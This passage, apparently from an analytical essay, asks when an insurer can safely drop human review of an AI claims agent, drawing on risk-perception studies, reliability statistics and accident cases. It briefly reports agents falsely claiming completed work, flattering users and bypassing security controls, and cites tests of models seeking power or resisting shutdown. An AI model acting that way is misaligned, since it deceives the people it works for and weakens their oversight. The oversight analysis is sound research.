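At a failure rate of 0.10 a year, an insurer without review has a 61% chance of going five years without a failure. Suppose 100 identical insurers all dropped review five years ago, and each now estimates the failure rate from its own record alone.

| Failures in five years | Insurers, out of 100 | Yearly rate the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 0 |
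| One | 30 | 0.2 |
| Two or more | 9 | 0.4 or more |

None of the insurers estimates the risk correctly. An estimate of 0.10 would require half a failure in five years, so the 61 insurers that had no failures conclude that the risk is negligible, and the 39 that had at least one think it is at least twice as large as it is. They all run the same system at the same risk for the same length of time, and none needs any bias beyond trusting its own experience. The average of their estimates is correct, but each firm decides alone, and most are too optimistic.

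An insurer that still has its reviewers learns even less about what would happen without them. Its failure rate is 0.02 a year, so it has a 90% chance of going five years without a failure, but that record shows how the agent and the reviewers perform together. Managers who cite it as proof that the agent can work alone credit the agent with the reviewers' work.

The students in Haifa could have gathered more evidence within moments by continuing to press, whereas an insurer has to wait a year for another year's evidence.

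### Users who have seen their agents fail

Managers who have never seen a disaster have probably seen many smaller failures, which could make them either more or less cautious. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted Reddit complaints about AI agents into 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring instructions or claiming to have done work that the agent hadn't done, and then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios about five of these kinds, said whether the same thing had ever happened to them, and rated on five-point scales how serious it was and how willing they would be to delegate again.

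People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this pattern to the description-experience gap.

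The comparison is reasonable but loose, because the gambling experiments are about how much weight people give to an event's probability, while this survey measured how bad they thought the event would be. People who have lived through a failure may also be right that it was minor. The survey recruited only frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after a very bad experience.

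These users are also very different from an executive deciding about review. Nearly half the participants were software engineers and only 5% worked in management. They were most familiar with ordinary failures, such as an agent agreeing with them too readily, which 15 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced. Fewer had seen the two kinds of failure that participants considered most serious: five of 17 had seen an agent bypass security controls, and only one of 14 had seen one expose confidential information. The survey therefore shows that people become relaxed about failures they have survived, most of which were small, but it doesn't test whether they also become relaxed about large ones. Experiments on near misses examine that more directly.

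Participants could be willing to delegate to the agent and still want to check its work. Those who had experienced a failure were more inclined to rewrite the agent's instructions or check its work by hand, while those who only imagined one tended to suggest restricting what the agent was allowed to do.

The survey also suggests that a firm may misjudge its risks if it estimates them by asking staff what goes wrong. Before reading any scenarios, participants had to describe a failure they remembered, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. How often they named each kind of failure was unrelated to how many people later recognised it from their own experience. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

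### After a disaster nearby

Company managers can also overrate a rare event. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied American firms that were close to a hurricane's path but escaped damage. One hurricane strike does not make another more likely, and the frequency of hurricanes on the American mainland had not changed since 1850, so a near escape should not have changed managers' estimates of the risk.

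The unharmed neighbours still increased their cash reserves by 1.1% of total assets, or about 15 million dollars on average, compared with firms farther away. The reserves grew for a year and returned to normal over the next. When cash peaked, these firms were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their official filings.

The neighbouring firms set aside far too much cash. A firm hit by a hurricane lost about 14 million dollars in market value, and the neighbours had only a 6% chance of being hit, so their expected loss was less than 1 million dollars. They were setting aside enough to cover the whole loss. The firms still had this money, but it earned little, and investors valued their cash less after the hurricane.

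The managers had probably not just discovered a risk they'd been ignoring, because they ran down the extra cash within two years instead of keeping it. Damage to the local economy is not a good explanation either, because American firms in earthquake zones also built up cash after violent earthquakes abroad. Firms raised their reserves the first and second time a hurricane came close, but not after that.

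Professional investors behave similarly. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers in a disaster region avoided the stocks of firms there much more than distant managers did, and that this aversion faded with time. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes by institutional shareholders on environmental proposals. Mutual funds became significantly more likely to support such proposals immediately after a hurricane struck the area around their headquarters, even at companies the hurricane had not affected.

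Households react for longer. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used records of American flood insurance policies from 1980 to 2007. After a large flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the flooded communities rose by up to 9%, then declined until, after nine years, he could no longer detect a difference. The price of a policy did not depend on whether a home had flooded. Most communities also had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about the risk.

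Unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one also responded, about a third as much. Their response was the same size whether or not the flooded community had a flood history like their own. If managers learn about AI in the same way, an accident at a foreign bank could frighten an insurer whose AI agent has nothing in common with the bank's.

A rise in caution after a disaster may be a correction rather than an overreaction. Gallagher reports the prevailing view that Americans buy too little flood insurance, so a flood may bring some homeowners closer to the right amount for a while. Their mistake would then be letting the policy lapse. Likewise, an insurer that restored human review after a competitor's disaster might be making the right decision for a poor reason.

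A community's memory of a flood can also fade even if no resident forgets it. Insurance coverage fell back to its old level faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that the arrival of people who hadn't lived through the flood contributed to the decline. Gallagher shows that migration alone could account for it. Companies have newcomers too, and a manager who joins four years after an accident may know of it only from a file.

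Financial experts can overestimate how often disasters happen even when none has happened nearby. emlyon's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions* describes an experiment in France in 2023 and 2024 by the economists Camille Cornand, Brice Corgnet and Pauline Gandré. They asked 346 finance experts and 590 other people how often countries had suffered an economic disaster, meaning a deep and lasting fall in output of more than 10%. In the historical data, the chance was 3% a year. The experts' average estimate was 15%, and the other group's was 21.8%.

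Because participants overestimated how often disasters happen, they put too little money into an asset that paid well except in a disaster. When the economists told them the true frequency, both groups lowered their estimates and took more risk. The correction worked less well on non-experts when it included descriptions of recent disasters such as the Covid-19 pandemic in Britain.

The experts made an error similar to that of the investors who overestimated the chance of a stock market crash, and part of the reason may again be that the question named a disaster. People also tend to guess too high when the true figure is small, as Lichtenstein and colleagues found with causes of death.

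### Losing faith in an algorithm

Managers might overestimate the danger of AI in particular. In forecasting experiments reported in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion." An insurer whose managers felt that way would keep its reviewers long after they had stopped being useful.

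Experiments with current AI systems support part of this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people use an AI tool less after they see it make more errors. The researchers expected reliance to also depend on whether the tool failed at easy or hard tasks, since failing at an easy task is a stranger mistake, but this had no significant effect.

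In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated probabilities and could revise them after seeing an AI's recommendation. Sometimes the AI contradicted something a participant was almost sure of, and the participant barely moved. The researchers treated these as cases where the participant would think the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, people revised their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this difference seems to have come from participants who seldom listened to the AI in the first place, rather than from a loss of trust after the mistake. When the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

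Aversion that comes from seeing errors offers little protection against rare failures, because better agents make fewer errors for people to see. Someone who distrusts a system that often makes mistakes may still trust a more reliable one too much.

### The error an executive is likely to make

People tend to overrate a rare disaster when they are told its odds or asked to estimate them, or when one has recently happened nearby or been in the news. They tend to underrate it when they have to judge from their own experience and that experience is short and uneventful. An executive deciding whether to remove human review from an AI agent usually has to judge from this kind of experience. Nobody can supply a trustworthy failure rate, and the firm has probably never had a catastrophic failure and has survived the small ones.

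That prediction is partly an inference. The studies of hurricanes and economic disasters found that professionals overestimated the risk. The best evidence that a short record makes people underrate a danger comes from students and other volunteers playing for small sums. Bankers' home purchases before the 2008 crash are one reason to think that professionals can also underrate a danger, but no experiment has put executives in charge of an AI agent for years and tracked what they believed about it.

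The executive's position also changes with the news. If managers react to AI disasters as they do to hurricanes, a widely reported one would make managers at other companies too cautious for a year or two. The fall in firms' trust in agents during 2026 may partly be a reaction of this kind. For the insurer in the running example, the periods of alarm and the periods of calm don't cancel out.

Suppose the company's managers estimate the failure rate without review at 0.25 for two years after an accident elsewhere, and at 0.0625 for the next eight. Their estimate averages 0.10 over the decade, which is the true rate. But they favour removing review whenever their estimate is below about 0.073, so they go without it for eight years out of ten, at an average cost of 4 million dollars a year. Overestimating the risk in the other two years doesn't offset this loss, because review was worth keeping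 then anyway.

For a firm with cursory review, the costly error is the opposite one, keeping the review. In the earlier example, such review costs 2 million dollars a year more than it saves. Managers who keep it because a news story frightened them would do better to check whether the reviewers are catching anything.

Underestimates probably matter more because of when managers make these decisions. Few managers will propose removing a safety check in the month after a famous accident. They are more likely to do so when nothing has gone wrong for years and the budget is tight, which is also when they are most likely to underrate the risk. Researchers could test this as Gallagher did with homeowners, by comparing when firms removed or restored review with when well-publicised AI accidents happened at companies that use unrelated systems. If firms restore review after each accident and remove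 it again a few years later, while the reliability of their agents has not changed, then managers are responding to their memories of accidents rather than to the risk.

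## What a short record without failures can and cannot show

Even an unbiased manager would find it hard to estimate the insurer's failure rate. A few years without a failure give very little information about an event that happens once in ten years, and sound reasoning from so little evidence can lead to the same decision as disaster myopia. Most of the useful results on this problem come from engineers who had to judge the safety of aircraft software and driverless cars long before insurers had AI agents.

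### The rule of three

Suppose rare automation failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of getting through n years without one is then e^(−λn). Statisticians usually set the upper bound on λ at the rate that would give a record without failures only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 2.996/n. After n years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

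After five years without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 a year, or more than one failure every two years. The bound falls to 0.10 after 30 such years and to the insurer's break-even rate of about 0.073 after 41. If there has been one failure, it takes about 47 years instead of 30 to show that the rate is below 0.10.

An insurer that has gone five years without a failure can't rule out a rate of 0.6 a year, but it shouldn't treat that upper bound as an estimate of its actual rate. It could also accept a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, seven years without a failure would be enough to put the rate below 0.10, but a firm whose rate really was 0.10 would have about a 50% chance of producing the same record.

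### What a careful manager would conclude

The rule of three uses only the record. A manager deciding about human review this year will also have some idea of the risk from other sources, and she can combine the two with Bayesian inference. She starts with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before she looks at the record. She then raises or lowers the probability of each rate according to how well it predicted the record.

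Suppose a sister company of the same size already runs the same agent without review, and our manager follows its record. Her prior for the unreviewed yearly failure rate, λ, is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.10, so she thinks low rates are more likely than high ones but rules out neither. This prior is proportional to e^(−10λ), and the chance of t years without a failure is e^(−λt). Multiplying them gives e^(−(10+t)λ), which is proportional to another exponential distribution. Her new estimate of the failure rate is the mean of that distribution, 1/(10+t).

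This is a special case of a formula from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Two numbers, a and b, describe the prior, and the estimate after x failures in t years is (a + x)/(b + t). Our manager has a = 1 and b = 10, as if she had already watched the agent for ten years and seen one failure.

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound from the record alone | The manager's estimate | Chance of so long a quiet spell if the true rate is 0.10 |
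|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.091 | 90% |
| 3.6 | 0.82 | 0.073 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 37% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 5% |

After about 3.6 years without a failure, her estimate falls below the break-even rate and she recommends dropping review. If the true rate is 0.10, the sister company has about a 70% chance of going that long without a failure. So a manager who starts with the right estimate and handles the evidence correctly will probably still cost the insurer 4 million dollars a year.

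She has made no error of reasoning. When she recommends removal, she still thinks there is a 37% chance that the failure rate is above the break-even. If she decided about many agents whose failure rates were distributed as her prior implies, she would do better on average by following the formula than by using the same evidence in any other way. But she would be wrong about most of the agents with a failure rate of 0.10.

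The result depends heavily on how firmly she holds her first estimate. A colleague whose prior is worth four failures in forty years also starts at 0.10, but he needs 14.5 years without a failure before he favours removal. A third person, whose prior is worth half a failure in five years, needs less than two. All three are reasoning properly from the same record, but they give different weight to what they knew beforehand, such as the supplier's test results or the firm's experience with similar software.

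### Telling careful inference from disaster myopia

A careful manager and a myopic one may both drop review in the fourth quiet year, so we can't tell from the decision alone which kind of manager made it. But their estimates of the risk change differently. The careful manager's estimate falls slowly, taking ten quiet years to halve and thirty to reach a quarter of its starting value, and it never reaches zero. Anyone who calls a disaster practically impossible after four quiet years has gone well beyond the evidence, unless they have strong reasons from outside the record.

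The two managers also react differently to a failure. If one happens at the end of the fourth year, the careful manager's estimate rises to 2/14, or about 0.14, and she will want 13 more years without a failure before she favours removal again. A myopic manager would be more alarmed at first but would forget sooner. The firms that built up cash after a nearby hurricane, and had run it down again within two years, behaved much more like the myopic manager.

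Another test is to ask the manager for a range of plausible failure rates. After 3.6 years without a failure, the careful manager should still allow a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.22 a year, or more than one failure every five years. A myopic manager will find that figure absurd. It also helps to ask whether the manager measures evidence by claims handled or by time passed. If the agent handled half as many claims last year, that year should count for about half as much evidence, but memory fades with time regardless of how much work the agent did. Auditors can check these things only if the firm wrote down its estimate and reasons before it decided.

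### Two records of the same years

The sister-company example avoids a difficulty that most firms will face. An insurer that still has reviewers can't observe its agent working alone, so its years without failures are mainly evidence about the failure rate with review.

In the running example, reviewers stop four out of five failures. If the manager knows only that the firm has suffered no disaster, a year with review therefore gives her only a fifth as much evidence about the agent as a year without it. Six such years should lower her estimate of the unreviewed rate from 0.10 to 0.089, and she should keep review. If she wrongly counts them as six years of the agent working alone, she lowers her estimate to 0.0625 and drops review.

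The accounts alone cannot show whether reviewers prevented a disaster during those six years, but the log of errors they caught can. Any fault serious enough to cause a disaster will appear in the log if someone stopped it, or in the accounts if nobody did. If the log contains no such fault, the agent has had six clean years and 0.0625 is the right estimate. If it contains one, the right estimate is 2/16, or 0.125, and the firm should keep its reviewers.

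It is hard to judge which entries in the log were that serious, because a reviewer who stops one wrong payment doesn't know whether the fault behind it would have kept causing errors for months. Developers of driverless cars have faced the same problem. Kalra and Paddock describe road tests in which trained operators took control when a failure seemed imminent, and the developers could then work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. An insurer could do something similar by replaying a caught error in a test system without a reviewer.

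Smaller faults in the log are also useful because there are more of them. Suppose reviewers catch 40 faults a year, and one in 400 would have grown into a disaster if they had missed it. That implies 0.10 disasters a year without review. The number of faults is easy to count, but the one-in-400 figure is much less certain. Replays and knowledge of the firm's other controls provide some evidence about it before a disaster happens.

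An empty log is reassuring only if the reviewers were paying attention, which the firm can check by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewers catch them. Even if they were, the log may understate the danger of removing review, since fraudsters who discover that nobody reads the claims will probably try things they didn't dare try before.

### Borrowing evidence from other firms and older versions

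If thirty insurers each ran an agent without review for a year and none had a failure, they would have thirty years of experience between them, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on the annual probability of failure at 0.10. This calculation requires that the firms use the same system for the same job and that their failures be independent.

A record without failures is evidence only about the job the agent was doing, which is easy to overlook. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. An agent with a spotless record on dental claims may do badly on storm damage claims, where the sums are larger and thousands of people file on the same day.

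Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose half of each insurer's failure rate of 0.10 per year comes from its own local faults, and the other half from faults in the shared model that would affect all thirty insurers at once. The chance that all thirty go a year without a failure is then 21%, compared with 5% if their failures were independent. Such a year is still good evidence about local faults, but it provides only one year of evidence about shared faults.

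Using agents from different suppliers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers once hoped to get extreme reliability by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that different teams make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard for any program, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, claims agents from different suppliers might all accept the same clever forgery.

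Firms also have little reason to publish their failures, so a record pooled across firms may understate them. Anyone trying to insure against these failures faces the same shortage of data.

The insurer's own record becomes less informative whenever the model changes. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every six months and the manager starts counting again each time. She then never has more than half a year of evidence, and her estimate never falls below 0.095. If she instead carries over a fixed share of the old evidence at each change, her estimate can reach the break-even only if that share is more than 86%, however long the agent runs without failing.

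Whether 86% is reasonable depends on what changed. A new model makes little difference to the relevance of the old record if a disaster would most likely start in the payment software or the policy database, but the record may have very little relevance if the disaster would start with the model's judgement. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse it could make the program, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards.

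Restarting the record with each new version discards past failures as well as successes, so it isn't always the cautious choice. A new version may be much safer than the old one, but the evidence for that has to come from tests or from knowledge of what the supplier changed, because the new version has no record of its own.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The classic papers on this subject concerned much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see the first failure, and Butler and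 Finelli thought that test budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

Fixing bugs doesn't get around this, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest hardly ever show up. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan that measured how a program's failure rate fell with each bug removed. They estimated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

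They also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion, software that has run for any length of time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. For the insurer, five years without a failure would mean an even chance of five more. A stronger claim needs support from something other than the record. An observer can conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that a system will probably run for a million only if they already believed this, or very nearly did, before the test began.

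They advised designing systems that don't need such reliable software. For example, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safeguards. Human review of an AI agent is a safeguard of this kind.

The insurer's requirement is about 100,000 times less strict than the flight computer's, but it is still hard to verify because the insurer has only one business to observe.

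Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. An insurer measuring a failure rate of 0.10 a year to within 20% would also need about 96 failures, which would take 960 years.

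Ten years on, driverless fleets have accumulated a great deal of this evidence. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that independent researchers found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles.

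But Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant result for deaths alone. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes no fatal crashes, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Road data are enough to answer the question for injuries but not yet for deaths, the rarest and worst outcome, even though Waymo could accumulate miles faster by putting more cars on the road.

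Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. It tests each new release separately before letting it carry passengers, rather than relying on the pooled record to approve it. The pooled miles are the right kind of evidence for judging a driverless car, since nobody was at the wheel to prevent a crash.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

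*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Every developer of a driverless car takes many precautions, so there is always some reason to trust the car before it goes on the road. The practical question is how much safe driving adds to that trust.

The post's author and others have tried to answer that with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The manager in the earlier example had to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly do. In the conservative version, an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and she uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

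Suppose the insurer's engineers are 80% sure, based on tests, that the unreviewed failure rate is at most 0.05, and claim nothing more about it. The most pessimistic prior puts that 80% at exactly 0.05 and the other 20% just above the break-even rate of 0.073, because a record without failures barely helps distinguish two rates so close together. With this prior, ten years without a failure raise the engineers' confidence that the rate is below break-even from 80% to 83%. They would need 67 years without a failure to reach 95%.

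The exponential prior let a manager change her mind in under four years, mostly because of the shape of the curve she had assumed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly concludes that an assessor can meet very strict requirements only by starting with very strong beliefs and good evidence for them.

A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), covers changes to the system. The assessor can state a belief about how the failure rates before and after a change are related, for instance that the new version is probably no worse, and then calculate how much the old record still counts. The method also works for records that contain a few failures.

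*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a further development called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The insurer could begin by dropping review for 5% of its claims. That would limit the damage from an early failure but slow the learning, since a year at 5% gives only about as much evidence as two and a half weeks of dropping review for all claims. If the 5% were all small claims, the insurer would learn little about large ones.

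### Forecasting rare failures from tests

An AI agent has an advantage over a flight computer or a car because a firm can test it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli recognized the value of faster testing in principle. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet their standard, but one that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years.

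Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year and the agent takes a minute over each. A thousand copies could work through thirty years of claims in three weeks. Someone would still have to determine which of the thirty million answers were wrong. The test claims would also have to resemble future claims, but old claims reflect past storms and frauds, which may differ from later ones.

Even thirty million tests may not include a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. A model that answers a request safely may still have a small chance of answering it dangerously. The researchers measure that chance, p, for each test request, either by calculating it directly from the model or by repeating the request many times, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p).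 According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. By extending a line through the ten highest scores, the researchers can test 1,000 requests and forecast how likely the most dangerous request among 100,000 is to get a dangerous answer.

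They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests of the worst single request, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average behaviour. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, although a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

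Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, because many tiny chances add up. The same is true of the insurer's claims. At a million claims a year and a failure rate of 0.10 a year, about one claim in ten million sets off a disaster.

Newer methods need less computation to measure such small chances. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, a standard technique that produces more of the rare outcomes and then corrects for the excess. For most requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same answer as 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to identify the half-written answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, and concentrate on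 those. This avoids training a second model to guide the search. When the aim is only to find failures, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes ranking which requests to try again, without estimating a probability for each.

These forecasts assume that future requests will be like the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they aren't. Testers also have to define the bad outcome in advance, which is possible for a chemical recipe that appears in one answer. But the insurer's disaster is a fault that runs for months while other controls miss it, so it depends on much more than one answer from the model.

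The forecasts are also too imprecise to settle the insurer's decision. If the true failure rate is 0.10, a forecast correct to within a factor of ten could be anywhere between 0.01 and 1, so it could fall on either side of the break-even rate of 0.073. But such a forecast could still show that a new version of the agent is a hundred times more dangerous than the one it replaces. The insurer could repeat the test each time the supplier changes the model, before the new version pays any claims.

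## How safety margins shrink under pressure to save money

A firm can lose human review of its AI through a series of cuts, each small enough for a department head to approve as a routine efficiency. Nobody may ever estimate the odds of a disaster or compare the 8 million dollars saved with the 12 million in added expected loss, so the firm can lose its review without anyone misjudging those odds.

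*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how hazardous industries drift into disasters this way. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, began by designing control systems for industrial plants. Accident records then led him to study the operators, and later the managers and regulators above them.

### Three limits on how people work

Rasmussen pictured work in an organisation as moving within three limits: the point where the organisation fails financially, the point where staff have more work than they can manage, and the limit of safe operation. People can do their jobs in many ways within these limits, and they keep trying small variations, which he compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

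Managers push for lower costs, and staff find the methods that take the least effort. These two steady pressures tend to move work away from the limits of what the organisation can afford and what staff can handle, and towards the limit of what is safe. Quarterly earnings targets can add to the pressure to cut costs.

People usually can't see the safety limit as they approach it. A well-designed plant has several defences against a major accident, so when someone weakens one, nothing visible happens. How far one department can safely reduce its checks also depends on what the others have done. Suppose the insurer's claims department relaxes its review because auditors check payments afterwards, while the auditors cut their checks because claims staff review everything. Each has a sensible reason, but neither knows that the other is doing less.

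One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. His diagram of its causes includes overloaded trucks, excess passengers, the design of the berth, pressure on sailing times and the crew's working patterns. These conditions came from decisions made at different times by people in different parts of the business, each trying to save money or time locally. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, something else would probably have set off an accident later.

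His evidence comes largely from accident inquiries, which leave out firms that cut costs without an accident or noticed the danger and pulled back. The cases therefore show that drift can lead to disaster but not how often it does. The model also doesn't predict how fast a firm will drift.

On this model, a safer machine may not make a firm safer, because when an improvement widens the margin of safety, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. An insurer whose new AI agent makes half as many mistakes may decide it needs only half as many reviewers.

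### An insurer that relaxes review in steps

Suppose the insurer's employees start by reviewing every payment. After two quiet years, the firm has them review a random quarter of payments instead. After two more, they review only the payments that the agent itself flags as doubtful. The costs and failure rates might look like this.

| What employees review | Cost of review a year | Failure rate | Expected loss a year | Total | Chance of two quiet years |
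|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | $8 million | 0.02 | $3 million | $11 million | 96% |
| A random quarter | $2 million | 0.03 | $4.5 million | $6.5 million | 94% |
| Flagged payments only | $1 million | 0.08 | $12 million | $13 million | 85% |

On these figures, moving to a review of a random quarter of payments is a good decision. The disaster the insurer faces is a fault that runs for months and affects thousands of payments, so the sample will soon include some of the bad ones. Moving to a review of only the payments the agent flags is a mistake. It saves another 1 million dollars a year but adds 7.5 million in expected losses, because a faulty agent may be confident about its wrong payments and never flag them.

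The managers will probably see two quiet years after either change. Whoever proposes the later cut can truthfully say that the firm has already reduced review by three quarters without harm, and that this cut saves only 1 million dollars, compared with 6 million last time, which makes it sound like the smaller risk. But once employees see only flagged payments, the firm loses its best way to find out that it has cut too much.

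### How damage became normal on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar sequence in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any, but the shuttles had come home safely, so the engineers studied the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and carried on. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

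Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. This contradicted a common explanation, that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. Pressure to launch still mattered, because it shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

NASA's flight records clearly showed the danger of launching Challenger in the cold. On the night before the launch, some engineers worried that the cold would stiffen the rings, but the discussion centred on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. The rings had heat damage on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, but on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. The air was at about 36 degrees when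 Challenger took off.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

The damaged rings were near misses, events that only luck or a late catch kept from becoming disasters. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. Students and NASA staff and contractors judged a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly higher than after a failure.

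In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to make choices in a simulated space mission. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group felt the risk was lower and was more likely to choose the dangerous option. Someone who doesn't know the odds can reasonably learn a little from surviving, but Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and still judged the extra risk unwarranted.

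A near miss can raise or lower a manager's estimate of the failure rate, depending on how she records it. Suppose the insurer's agent, running without review, starts making wrong payments, and the firm finds out the next day only because a clerk happens to query one. Engineers think such a fault would have run for months half of the time. The manager starts with an estimate of 0.10 and the exponential prior used earlier. Her estimate falls to 0.091 if she records only another year without a disaster, but it should rise to about 0.17 if she also counts the fault.

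Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Reassurance is by far the more common reaction, according to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace health and safety specialists. The 2012 experiments used hypothetical scenarios, including evacuating before a hurricane and drilling for oil in deep water, so they can't show how strong the effect is in a company where managers have years to think and real money to lose.

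### The second operator in Uber's test cars

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, a few months after the company removed a human check. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed account.

On the evening of 18 March, the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles an hour. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

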